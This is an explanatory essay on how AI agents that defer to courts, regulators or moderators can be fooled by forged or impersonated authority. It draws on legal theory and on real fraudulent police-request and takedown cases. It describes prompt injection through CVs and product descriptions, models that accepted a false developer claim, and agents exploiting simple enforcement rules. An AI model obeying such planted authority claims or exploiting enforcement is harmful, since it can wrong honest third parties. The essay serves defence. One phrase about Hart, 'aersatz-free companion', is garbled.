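# Impersonated and Forged Authority as a Threat to AI Deference

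## Why an AI agent might defer to a court, regulator or moderator

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or removing content, often without anyone approving each step. In its work it encounters questions that an outside body is responsible for settling. A court decides whether a seller infringed a trademark, a regulator decides whether a product may go on sale, and a platform moderator decides whether a post breaks the rules. Any such decision is a ruling, whether it is an order, a notice, a permission or a prohibition. An agent defers when it acts on the ruling instead of its own judgment of the case. Developers have a good reason to want deference, because it leaves contested questions to human institutions. But it also gives power to anyone who can pose as the institution (impersonation) or fake one of its rulings (forgery).

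Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to moderate its listings. The agent reads complaints, checks listings against the marketplace's rules, and can hide an item, freeze a payout or delete an account. It receives a notice with a court's name and seal, a case number, and an order to delete a long-standing seller's account for dealing in counterfeits. The agent has seen no evidence against the seller and knows of no lawsuit. Ignoring a real order would put the marketplace in breach of the law and leave fake goods on sale, but obeying one forged by a rival seller would ruin an honest business. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists moderators of organizational rules among the human roles that agents are taking on, and warns that agents in such roles may strain and eventually break the institutions people maintain.

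### Enforcement without police

The agent could look at the listings and judge for itself, but one reason to defer to a court is that the state can fine the marketplace. The threat of a fine does little to explain why an agent would defer to moderators or professional bodies. Even a court needs the marketplace to delete the account, and perhaps a payment firm to stop the transfers and other marketplaces to turn the seller away.

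An account that covers all these bodies comes from a legal scholar and a political scientist, Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, a paper that the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published in 2012. Their model leaves out the police altogether. Two buyers purchase from one seller, period after period. The seller takes the price P in advance, bears a cost c to deliver as promised, and now and then gets a chance to cheat and save c. The buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for one period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight the seller puts on next period's profit. Losing one buyer then costs the seller δ(P − c), and losing both costs 2δ(P − c). The model concerns the case in between:

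δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c)

With a price of 100, a cost of 55 and δ of 0.9, the seller saves 55 by cheating. A boycott by one buyer would cost the seller 40.5 in future profit, which is too little to deter cheating, but a boycott by both would cost 81, which is enough. Each buyer therefore has reason to punish the seller only if the other will too.

But the buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. Each has a private standard, which Hadfield and Weingast call an "idiosyncratic logic", and neither can inspect the other's. A delivery on day ten may be fine for one buyer and useless to another, a manufacturer who keeps no stock. So they need a third party whose verdicts both can look up. In a later restatement, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast call this third party a "classification institution", after machine learning classifiers, which sort data under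 labels as a spam filter sorts mail. A classifier institution, for short, might be a merchant guild, a council of village elders or a supreme court. In the model, it labels conduct as wrongful or not but does not punish anyone. The labels let the buyers boycott the same seller at the same time.

A buyer who joins a boycott gives up a period of trade, even when the seller cheated only somebody else. Hadfield and Weingast explain why a self-interested buyer would still join. A buyer gains from the shared standard as long as it condemns enough of the conduct that this buyer minds. If the buyer sits out a boycott, the other buyer infers that the standard no longer serves that buyer's interests and gives up on boycotts too, and the seller goes back to cheating them both. Buyers in the model therefore join to protect themselves in future, not because they care about justice. The buyer who starts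 the first boycott takes a larger risk, giving up two periods of trade where the follower gives up one, and so needs a standard that fits that buyer's own views more closely.

Deleting a seller's account is a boycott in this sense. If only one marketplace deletes the account, the counterfeiter opens a shop on another. An agent that set aside a court's finding because it read the evidence differently would be like a buyer who doesn't join the boycott. Other firms would have slightly less reason to expect the court's rulings to have any effect.

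### What the institution has to be like

Only some bodies that issue verdicts can fill this role. Hadfield and Weingast derive the features such a body needs from the buyers' self-interest, and their list is close to the one that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller used to identify law.

| Attribute | What it does for coordination |
|---|---|
| Publicity: anyone can consult the classifications and the materials behind them | Each participant can look up how conduct counts, and knows that the others can too. |
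| Clarity: the materials yield one answer, without contradiction | People who read them separately reach the same verdict, so a refusal to punish has only one explanation: the refuser no longer backs the system. |
| Uniqueness: everyone consults the same institution | Nobody spends a boycott on conduct that the others judge by a different list. |
| Authoritative stewardship: one recognised body settles doubtful cases, as a supreme court does or the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland | Disagreements end in a single answer before they divide the people who enforce. |
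| Stability: classifications last | Punishing costs something now and pays off only later, so it is worth doing only if today's standard survives. |
| Generality: the standard is abstract and covers the interests of everyone whose help enforcement needs | Each enforcer has a stake in it, and can reason from it to a case nobody foresaw. |
| Impersonal reasoning: the result does not depend on who applies the rules | Participants can predict a ruling without knowing the judge's interests. |
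| Open process: the parties can bring evidence and arguments, and the reasoning is public | Someone with unusual circumstances can count on a hearing, and so has reason to support the system beforehand. |

Hadfield and Weingast add two more, prospectivity and congruence: rules should look forward, and rulings should match the rules already announced.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *What is Law?*, a commentary under the same title, calls the model an existence proof that legal order can in principle arise without central enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast show that clarity and uniqueness are enough for this result, but they only conjecture how much ambiguity it could survive, and they do not model how a community comes to pick one institution over another. Generality, as they use it, need not cover everyone. If enforcement needs only the elite, the standard need only protect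 the elite, and peasants can be cheated freely. An institution can therefore have every attribute on the list and coordinate people without being just. The model also does not address what reasons a law gives a person to obey it, which is a question Joseph Raz and other legal philosophers ask.

Hadfield and Weingast cite historical examples of the model, including ancient Athens, which had a working legal order but no specialised enforcement agency, medieval Iceland, and Gold Rush California. The model gives at most part of the reason to comply with a modern court, which has bailiffs to enforce its rulings. It fits a professional body or a platform moderator better, since much of their power comes from other people's willingness to act on their decisions.

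### What an agent must know in order to join in

An agent can take part in such an order only if it can find out what the order requires. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence, and it is the subject of her 2026 book chapter, *Can AI Be Governed?* *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, takes the term from that chapter and defines it as the capacity to discern and adhere to a group's implicit social order and so avoid exclusion. The description of Hadfield's research project on Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page is broader and includes taking part in how people make, maintain and change their rules.

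On either definition, an enforcer needs to know more than the general rules. The marketplace agent may receive a trade association's blacklist, a foreign court's ruling and an angry customer's complaint in legal language, all of which classify the same seller as dishonest. Deleting the seller's account contributes to collective enforcement only if the agent is following the same classification as the others. Otherwise, one business loses its account and nothing else changes. The agent therefore has to know whose rulings count, and researchers have begun to test whether it could learn that by watching a community.

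Current models struggle to learn even simple rules by watching. Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer, a small Gemma model, among two other agents who were answering exam questions and who shared their reasoning only with those who kept an unstated rule. The 48 rules were arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", so that no model could know them from training. A newcomer that broke the rule was refused without explanation. Newcomers given only a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to pick up the rule, even when a frontier model was used. Adding a component to infer and apply the rule helped considerably, but the newcomers then also copied the other agents' personal quirks. They kept doing so when the researchers capped answers at 200 words and chose quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening every answer with a sonnet. With the strongest model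 inferring the rule, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

The test is harsher than the marketplace agent's daily work, because courts do not usually enforce made-up words and they give reasons. Still, it suggests why a published ruling is so useful to an agent, since the ruling states what the agent would otherwise have to guess from other people's reactions. The test is also somewhat worrying, because a model that copies whatever members of a group do, and cannot pick out the part that matters, may have similar trouble with a notice, where the seal, the case number and the official tone are all surface features.

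An agent that enforces rules also gives others a reason to deceive it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, even when nobody has trained or prompted them to. The more robust mechanisms tracked each agent's reliability over time and raised the penalties for repeated misbehaviour. Deleting an account whenever a court notice arrives is a very simple mechanism, and a rival seller could exploit it by forging a notice to remove a competitor.

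### How the notice reaches the model

What the agent can know about the notice depends on how it takes in text. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. A program around the model assembles that sequence from a system prompt, where the marketplace sets out the agent's duties and powers; messages from users, such as the marketplace's staff; tool results, such as the contents of an email or a web page; and notes that the agent stored earlier. When the model's continuation contains a request to use a tool, say to delete an account, the program carries it out, appends the result and runs the model again. Hugging Face's technical documentation, *Chat templates*, shows how a list of messages, each labelled with its speaker, becomes one sequence in which special tokens mark where each turn begins.

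The court notice, which the agent fetched from the inbox as a tool result, sits in the same run of text as the marketplace's instructions. Role labels are supposed to keep the two apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these labels also set rank. The system prompt outranks the user, and a tool result should inform the model without commanding it. The paper's experiments indicate that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label.

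This opens the way to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material an agent will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. A job applicant, for instance, might hide a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve it. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by fixing in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. He advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and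 limiting what it can do when it is confused.

Developers of the CV screener can at least aim for a model that ignores every instruction in a CV, because a CV should never give it orders. The marketplace agent is harder to protect because the marketplace wants it to act on court orders, which also arrive as outside text. A flat rule against following instructions in tool results would protect the agent from fake orders but also make it ignore real ones. A fake order can also look like an ordinary official letter, without hidden text or odd phrasing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and that identifying them with a filter becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

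Hadfield and Weingast assume this difficulty away in their model of the two buyers. Every player can freely consult the institution to learn how it classifies any act, so a false report of a ruling would fool nobody. They also set aside the buyer who threatens an honest seller with a boycott to extract money. These simplifications are reasonable in a paper about why people punish, but they exclude the marketplace agent's situation. Publicity, neutrality and an open hearing are features of the court and its procedures, and a forger can copy the seal, case number and tone without being a court or holding a hearing. The model gives the agent a reason to act on what the court decided, but the agent has only a message in its inbox, which may be forged.

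## What can be faked: the issuer, the ruling, the power to rule and the delivery

Some ways of misleading the marketplace agent don't require a forged court notice. A rival seller could send it a real order that an appeal court overturned last year, and the order would pass a test for forged signatures because its signature is real.

### Three questions about one notice

The agent has good reason to delete the account only if the court named on the notice issued it, that court has the authority to decide what happens to this seller's account on this marketplace, and the court is an institution that deserves deference. Authentication establishes who issued a message. Authorization establishes that the issuer is entitled to decide this matter for this agent. Legitimacy consists of the qualities that make an institution worth deferring to at all.

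A yes to one of the three questions does not guarantee a yes to the next, though people rarely separate them because in everyday life the answers usually arrive together. A letter with the tax office's name on it, for example, usually does come from the tax office and concerns tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) includes an example from Lea Brilmayer in which a speaker is authenticated but not authorized. At a board meeting, the chairman proposes a date for the next meeting and takes silence as consent. Then a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. Everyone can see who is speaking, but the board's silence now commits it to nothing, because a window washer has no power to put proposals to the board.

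An institution can have the power to decide without being legitimate. Political philosophers call a state a de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because they, or enough of its officials, believe it has the right to rule. That belief may be wrong, and philosophers disagree about what would make it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes views on which legitimacy depends on how an institution reaches its decisions from views on which it depends at least partly on the values those decisions realise. An agent could therefore know that a court issued an order within its powers and still not know whether the court deserves deference.

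Legitimacy does not help with authentication either. If anything, it encourages forgery, because a forger gains most by imitating the court people trust most.

Someone who forges a court order against a seller needs no case against the seller and only has to get the order's source and form right. According to the encyclopedia's entry on authority, most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives are "content-independent" reasons. The duty to follow them comes from who issued them and in what form, whatever they tell people to do. Joseph Raz argues further that a directive also excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. An agent that treats the court's order as binding in this sense sets aside the seller's clean record and its own doubts about the accusation. Raz limits what a directive can exclude, however. A manager's instruction may exclude the thought that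 another task would be more efficient, but not the thought that the task is dangerous.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with language models in which authentication failed while authorization held. A user claimed, without credentials, to have helped develop each of five models, and every model replied that it could not verify the claim. The researchers then invited the models to write questions that only a developer could answer, and to mark the answers. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen and Mistral declared the user verified after marking answers drawn from public documentation, and Llama also accepted the user as its developer.

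Yet when the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral what new access a verified developer would get, both said none. Llama still refused to hand over server names and passwords. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is only what the models reported about their own permissions, because the researchers observed no use of tools. The false developer sought privileges that the models did not grant, but the marketplace agent can already delete accounts, so a forger may only need to deceive it about who sent the notice.

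### How officials tell what is law

Courts and civil servants face the authorization question every day. The best-known account of how they answer it is by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the shared test its officials use to identify valid law. By his definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, this rule specifies a feature that people take as a "conclusive affirmative indication" that another rule belongs to the group. In a tiny kingdom, that feature might be enactment by the king. A modern state uses several such features, usually including a constitution, statutes and court precedents, and ranks them in case they conflict.

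Hart applies the test to a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council had the power to make it and followed the procedure set by an order of the Minister of Health. The minister's order is valid because a statute gave the minister power to make such orders. The statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes this last rule valid. Officials simply use it, much as people once used the metre bar in Paris to define a metre without asking whether the bar itself was a metre long. Whether a country has a particular rule of recognition is therefore a question of fact about what its officials do.

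Hart's rule of recognition identifies general rules, and aersatz-free companion, the rule of adjudication, identifies who may settle disputes, but a similar chain of tests applies to the order behind the marketplace's notice. Calling the order valid means that a judge with power over this kind of case made it by the procedure the court's rules require, that a statute set up the court and gave it that power, and that the country's officials treat such statutes as law.

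The page shows only marks of authority, the features by which people recognise a ruling, and none of the links. When no one is forging them, the marks accompany valid rulings, so people rely on them. Most people have little else to go on, for reasons Hart describes. Officials have to share the test of legal validity and criticise colleagues who depart from it, but ordinary citizens need only obey, and perhaps a majority have no general idea of what makes a law valid. A forger can exploit this division of labour by producing the marks without any of the links.

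Ohio makes this distinction in its criminal law. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Using sham legal process*, a document is "lawfully issued" if its issuer followed the constitution and the applicable statutes and rules, which is close to Hart's test. A sham document fails this standard, purports to be a court order or to settle someone's rights, and is designed to make another person believe it is lawful. An honest but botched order also fails the standard, but it is not a sham because nobody designed it to deceive.

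Passing Hart's test settles whether a law is authorized, but not whether it is legitimate. Hart explicitly distinguishes calling a law valid from calling the legal system worth supporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of ostracism, the banishment of a citizen, in ancient Athens. One can know that ostracism was part of Athenian law without knowing enough about Athens to tell whether it was justified. Raz denied that people have even a provisional duty to obey the law, whether or not the state is just.

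The test does not always give an answer. The White House and American agencies issue many genuine orders, memos, guidance documents and letters. Piatt (2022) argues in *The Rule of Recognition and Presidential Power* that the rule of recognition fails to show which of them have the force of law. The marketplace could face the same problem with a letter from a product-safety regulator. The letter might be authentic and still be advice that the regulator has no power to impose.

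Something like Hart's chain also applies to moderators and professional bodies, although they do not issue law. A moderator's decision gets its authority from the platform's policies, which get theirs from the terms that users accepted.

### Six kinds of fake

The table sorts the ways to abuse an institution's name by the question on which each misleads the agent.

| Fake | How it might reach the marketplace | Where the agent goes wrong |
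|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real body | A rival seller writes as the clerk of a real court. | Authentication |
| Forging or altering a real body's ruling | The rival makes up an order under the court's seal, or changes the account number in a real one. | Authentication |
| Inventing a body | The order comes from a "commerce tribunal" that no state set up. | Authorization if a real group uses the name; authentication if nobody does |
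| Reusing a genuine ruling | The order has expired, an appeal court has overturned it, or it concerns another seller. | Authorization: the ruling does not decide this case |
| Claiming delegated power | A "brand protection agency" writes that the court has put it in charge of removals. | Authorization |
| Injecting text that claims institutional backing | A seller's product description includes a note, addressed to automated reviewers, that a regulator has cleared the item. | Authentication, often because the agent never asks who wrote the text |

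The last column omits legitimacy because a forger doesn't need to deceive the agent about whether courts deserve deference. The forger relies on the agent correctly believing that they do.

Impersonation and forgery often occur together, as in the forged court orders and police requests that have deceived companies, but either can occur alone. A caller may pose as a court clerk without ever producing a document, and a seller's competitor may send a forged court order without hiding their own identity.

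Altered orders are harder to catch than wholly forged ones. If the rival seller takes a real order against a counterfeiter and changes only the account number, the judge, date and case number will all match the court's records, and only a comparison of the full text would show the change. *Part I Forgery and Kindred Offences* of Britain's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 lists eight ways in which a document can be false, including naming a maker who did not make it or never existed, citing an authority that nobody gave, and bearing a false date. It also counts changing a real document so that it becomes false in any respect as making a false one.

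An invented body can be open about who runs it. David Wynn Miller led a "federal postal court" in the United States, and someone filed its supposed judgment for 11.5 million dollars against a mortgage company for registration in Connecticut. The ABA Journal's *Judge of bogus 'postal court' files judgments* reports that a federal judge struck out the judgment and called the court "a sham". Proof that the judgment came from Miller's court would not have given it any legal force.

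A reused ruling passes every test of authenticity because it is authentic. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, study a closely related fault in AI-written legal answers. They argue that one can judge a legal source only by whether it supports a claim in a given context, which includes the place, the date, the court and the stage of the case. In their example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks how long there is to appeal. A real and relevant rule gives 30 days, but that rule is for private parties, and the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is involved.

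Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scheme on 18 answers they had written themselves, so the exercise shows that annotators can score the separate faults but doesn't measure how common those faults are. Their questions still suit the marketplace well, because the agent would have to ask whether the order is still in force, whether it names this seller, and whether it came from a court whose decisions count here. British law on identity documents recognises the same kind of misuse. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, it is an offence to use a genuine passport that belongs to someone else or that the holder obtained improperly, as well as to use a false one.

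Someone who claims delegated power usually offers the claim itself as the evidence. The agency tells the marketplace that it acts for the court, and its letter is the only evidence that it does. American evidence law has faced the same problem in deciding when a supposed spokesman's words count against a company. The older common-law rule required independent proof that the company had authorised the speaker. Since 1997 the federal rule has let a judge consider the statement too, but the statement cannot establish the speaker's authority by itself. That seems a sensible standard for the agent, which would treat the letter as a reason to ask the court about the agency but would still need the court's answer.

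Unlike the other fakes, injection concerns delivery. The injected text can itself claim to be from a regulator, quote an expired permit or cite a body that does not exist. But the seller controls the product description, and a regulator would have no reason to issue decisions there, so the agent could reject the note as a ruling without studying its wording. However, the work on role confusion suggests that a model may attribute a note in a regulator's style to the regulator before checking where the text appeared.

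### Bad rulings that are not fakes

If a judge misreads the evidence and condemns an honest seller, the order is wrong but genuine. In law, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, a forgery must "tell a lie about itself", so a document is not a forgery merely because it contains false statements.

English courts have disagreed about the boundary. One court held that a certificate valuing jewellery was false because the jewellery did not exist, and another thought that decision mistaken. The Court of Appeal kept the ruling but narrowed it. A document is false in this way only if certain circumstances had to exist before anyone could properly make it, and they did not. On that approach, an order recording a hearing that never took place might be a false document if the law required a hearing first, but an order that records a real hearing and gets the facts wrong would not be.

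The agent should respond differently to a mistaken order than to a forged one. Hart compares a judge's decision to an umpire's, which has a special status even when a spectator can see that it is wrong. If an order is mistaken, it is normally up to the seller to appeal it. If the agent treated every order it thought mistaken as a forgery, it would again be judging cases for itself. An institution that uses its real powers unjustly is not faking anything either. The agent's doubt is then about legitimacy, and better authentication would only confirm that the unjust order is real.

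A thief who takes over a clerk's account, or a corrupt clerk, can send out an order that no judge made. The order is forged, but it comes through the court's own channel, so nobody has to imitate the court's address or signature. The agent can carry out its checks correctly and still get the wrong answer. The court has failed to control its accounts, and the agent has a chance of noticing only if it has a second source, such as the public case file.

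Finally, an AI may cite a ruling that it has made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case that Taranukhin and Shwartz recount, the court sanctioned lawyers who had filed non-existent cases and quotations generated by ChatGPT. Nobody had impersonated an authority or tried to deceive the model. The marketplace agent could similarly recall a precedent against the seller that no court ever set. Filters for hostile messages would not help, because there would be no message to filter. The agent would need to be as suspicious of its own memory of a ruling as of a message from a stranger, and look the case up. The models that verified a developer made a related mistake, because their only evidence was a quiz that they had written and marked themselves.

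### Four hard cases

Suppose the judge in charge of the case emails the marketplace from a private account late on a Friday, asks it to delete the seller's account at once, and promises the paperwork on Monday. A private address is weak evidence of who is writing, but suppose a telephone call to the judge confirms that the judge wrote the email. A judge can change other people's duties only by following a procedure, just as Oxfordshire's councillors could not have made a by-law in a pub conversation. The agent therefore has a request from the judge but no ruling.

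However, some courts may allow urgent orders in unusual forms, so an informal email could be a valid order if the court's rules permit it. The agent should look for an order in the court's own records. If it finds one, it can act on that order and treat the email only as a tip. If it finds none, it should wait, even though the judge is real and sincere.

**A court without jurisdiction signs the order.** The court and its signature are real, but the court is in a country where neither the seller nor the marketplace does business. The order is authentic, but the court has no authority to bind them, even though the order may be valid in its own country. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on legal positivism gives a constitutional parallel. Canada's Constitution of 1982 came from an Act of the British Parliament, but if that Parliament tried to repeal it now, the repeal would have no legal effect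 in Canada. A valid signature does some harm here, because an agent that has just completed a difficult check may assume it has finished and not check jurisdiction.

An order is harder to assess when the court arguably has jurisdiction, perhaps because the seller ships a few parcels a year to that country. Hart observes that every rule has a core where it clearly applies and a fringe where there are reasons on both sides, and this holds for rules about which courts may decide what. An agent that rejected such an order based on its own interpretation of those rules would be deciding a question meant for judges. It can reasonably set aside an order from a court with no connection to the case, but it should refer doubtful orders to the marketplace's lawyers, who can contest jurisdiction before a court.

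**A stranger's email quotes a genuine order.** An unknown person writes that a court has found the seller guilty of counterfeiting, pastes in part of the order, and tells the marketplace to delete the account. The stranger's lack of authority over the marketplace is not a reason to discard the email, because the stranger claims only to be passing on the court's decision. The agent has to authenticate the court as the issuer, and it can do that without knowing who sent the email if it can find the order at its source. If the order is there, it has the same force as if the court had written to the marketplace directly.

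The danger is that the email may ask for more than the order requires. The full order might cover three listings but not the account, an appeal court might have suspended it, or the stranger might have left out the paragraph that gives the seller 30 days to respond. Taranukhin and Shwartz use the term "partial support" for a source that backs a narrower claim than the one someone bases on it, and the term fits here. The stranger's instruction to delete the account has no authority of its own, so the agent should read the whole order and do what it requires, which may be less than the stranger asked for.

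**Two bodies each claim to be the regulator.** One tells the marketplace to remove the seller's products, and the other tells it to leave them up. Both notices are authentic and come from real organisations, but each organisation believes the other has no standing.

A fake court is sometimes easier to identify than it seems. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Members of Fake Courts Are Facing Real Jail Time* describes "common law courts" in the United States, many of whose members believe that their judgments override those of federal courts. The members may well be sincere, but Hart's test is whether officials use a body's judgments to identify the law. Officials do not use these judgments that way, so the courts are invented and the agent can ignore them.

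The main difficulty comes when the officials themselves are divided. Hart's example is South Africa in the 1950s. The courts declared certain measures of the legislature invalid, so the legislature created a special court to hear appeals from such decisions, and this court reversed them. The ordinary courts then declared the special court unlawful and its judgments void. The government gave up, but Hart thought that if it had persisted, the country would have alternated endlessly between two views of what counted as law. Nobody could have resolved the dispute by checking more carefully, because the test officials would normally apply was itself in dispute.

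Nor can the agent ask officials which side is right. The notes to the third edition of Hart's book raise a worry about circularity, since officials' practice fixes the rule of recognition but the law determines who the officials are. Legal philosophers have proposed solutions, but an agent would still face this problem if two rival regulators each had their own staff and a friendly tribunal. If the regulators sit in different countries, each may be right under its own law, and the agent can follow each for sales in that country. If they claim the same territory, neither notice should determine what the agent does until the people responsible for the marketplace have chosen how to respond. Much of the agent's work can continue in the meantime, since Hart expected most legal business to go on as before in such a split, and neither regulator will dispute many of the rulings.

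## Fake court orders and police requests that deceived people and companies

Staff at phone companies, search engines and hospitals had to decide whether to act on messages from people who said they were police officers, judges or doctors long before anyone gave such decisions to an AI agent. Many acted on fake messages, and in most recorded cases an identifiable check would have caught the fake.

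### Emergency requests from real police accounts

American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's records from a phone company or social network. In an emergency, Title 18 of the U.S. Code allows a company to give records to a government body without one if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait. No judge has to sign an emergency data request, and the company is usually free to refuse it. A company that complies is deferring to the officer's account of the emergency.

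KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, described how criminals exploit the exception. They break into a police email account, for instance by trying passwords leaked from other websites, and email a company claiming that someone will suffer or die unless it sends the data at once. This takes little skill, and a criminal needs only one officer's account. The United States alone has about 18,000 police jurisdictions. In April 2021 a British teenager was advertising fake requests for 100 to 250 dollars each.

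One fake request asked Discord, a chat platform, for the internet addresses behind accounts tied to an 18-year-old's phone number, and Discord complied. It later explained that it had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but that an intruder was using the account. Discord had treated the genuine account as proof of who was writing, and had no separate confirmation from the police department.

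According to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Apple and Meta gave hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. Apple accepted requests sent from a law enforcement agency's official email address, and its guidelines made further confirmation optional, saying that the officer's supervisor "may be contacted". Because an email from a hacked account comes from the official address, only contacting the supervisor could have exposed the fraud.

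A later Bloomberg report, which BusinessWorld reprinted as *Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data*, added Google, Snap and Twitter to the list of companies that had complied. Criminals used the data to harass women and children and extort sexual images from them. Both reports rely largely on anonymous sources, though Discord confirmed its own case. Nobody knows how many fake requests succeeded, because a company that was deceived often has no way to tell.

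Companies usually granted emergency requests. Claims Journal reports that Apple granted 93% of 1,162 requests in the second half of 2020, and Meta granted 77% of 21,700 in the first half of 2021. Most were presumably real, and a security researcher quoted in the same report said that quick answers had saved lives. But a forger could also conclude from these figures that a plausible request usually works.

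404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop* describes a court record alleging that a man posed as a police officer and emailed Verizon from a ProtonMail account, which anyone can open. Verizon, unlike Discord, apparently didn't check the sender's email address. It sent him a woman's address and phone logs, and he drove to where he thought she lived, carrying a knife.

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned that the fraud was spreading as criminals sold hacked government accounts and taught each other the method. One seller offered real stolen subpoenas to support fake requests. PayPal had refused a fake request about a child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, check that the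 legal codes match the country the request supposedly came from, and contact the sender and the originating authority if they become suspicious.

Part of that advice is weak, because a reviewer who replies to a hacked account is writing to the hacker, and a good forgery arouses no suspicion. Calling the authority works better, provided the reviewer finds the number independently and calls routinely. According to KrebsOnSecurity, intruders even sent a false alert from a real fbi.gov address to thousands of police bodies in November 2021, by exploiting a coding error in an FBI portal.

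The method still worked in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that Revolut, a British financial company with more than 80 million customers, answered emergency requests that fraudsters sent from a genuine government email domain. The fraudsters obtained passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories, and apparently targeted rich customers with cryptocurrency businesses. If Revolut's account of what happened is accurate, it made the same mistake as Discord.

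### Call-backs and portals

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Bloomberg that companies should call back to confirm requests and push police to use dedicated online portals. To call back, a company has to know whom to call. Mark Rasch, a former prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that no validated list exists of people entitled to make emergency requests, and that any such list would change constantly. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, suggested that the FBI could vouch for all local police, but doubted that it could vet a request from a tiny department in real time.

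Request portals do some of this checking in advance. Kodex, a company founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, registers officials and gives higher ratings to those with a long history of valid requests. It also shares what its clients learn, so that a fake request sent to one company can be blocked at the others. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests Kodex processed in a year, about 30%, failed a second round of verification, and that Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 police users. Some of the 485 may have been genuine, since an honest officer who never answered a follow-up question might also fail.

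Criminals have responded by advertising Kodex accounts for sale. A rating does little to stop someone who takes over the account of an officer with a good record, because the record comes with the account. This limits the reputation tracking that Ye and Steinhardt found more robust among AI agents. Paganini (2025), in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*, reports that criminals created a fake account on Google's portal. Google disabled the account before anyone used it to make a request, according to ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (2025). A company can check a new user more carefully than it could check every email, but if it admits an impostor, all of that impostor's later requests look genuine.

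Donahue also described a slower fraud that could be used against the marketplace agent, which can freeze payouts. The impostor first asks a company only to freeze an account. This seems like a small favour because it reveals no data, and it starts a relationship. Weeks later, the same "officer" asks the company to move the money to a wallet that investigators supposedly control. An agent that remembered the earlier request as a sign of good faith would be more vulnerable to this fraud than one with no memory of it.

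### Court orders that no court made

Google often hides a page from its search results when someone sends it a court order finding the page libellous, even if the order is addressed only to the page's author. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles* reprints the introduction to a 2021 study of such orders by Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA. It begins with a fake Florida judgment, sent to Google in 2016, against a reporter who had written about the company MergeworthRX. Google hid the article. The judgment's case number belonged to a different lawsuit, and MergeworthRX had never sued the reporter.

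Volokh came across the practice by accident. In an interview with Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, he described a call from Matthew Chan, whose critical review of a dentist had disappeared from Yelp. Yelp had removed it in response to a court order against a "Mathew Chan" of Baltimore, who apparently did not exist. Volokh searched court records and then Lumen's archive for similar orders and found one signed by a "circuit judge" of the Los Angeles Superior Court, which has no circuit judges. The court had no such order on file. Other forgeries used the names of dead judges or, as Lumen (2017) reported, a notary number such as 12345678.

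Forgery was only one of the methods he found.

| What Volokh found | Number | Would the court's records expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently forged orders | Over 90 | Usually, because the court has no such order |
| Real lawsuits against defendants who seem not to exist | Over 30 | No, because a judge made the order |
| Real defendants who seem to have falsely admitted writing the page | Probably over 30 | No, for the same reason |
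| Judgments won by default, with little effort to find the defendant | About 60 | Only partly, since the file may show how the plaintiff gave notice |
| Orders that target official documents or news articles the defendant did not write | About 10 | Only if someone reads the list of web addresses |

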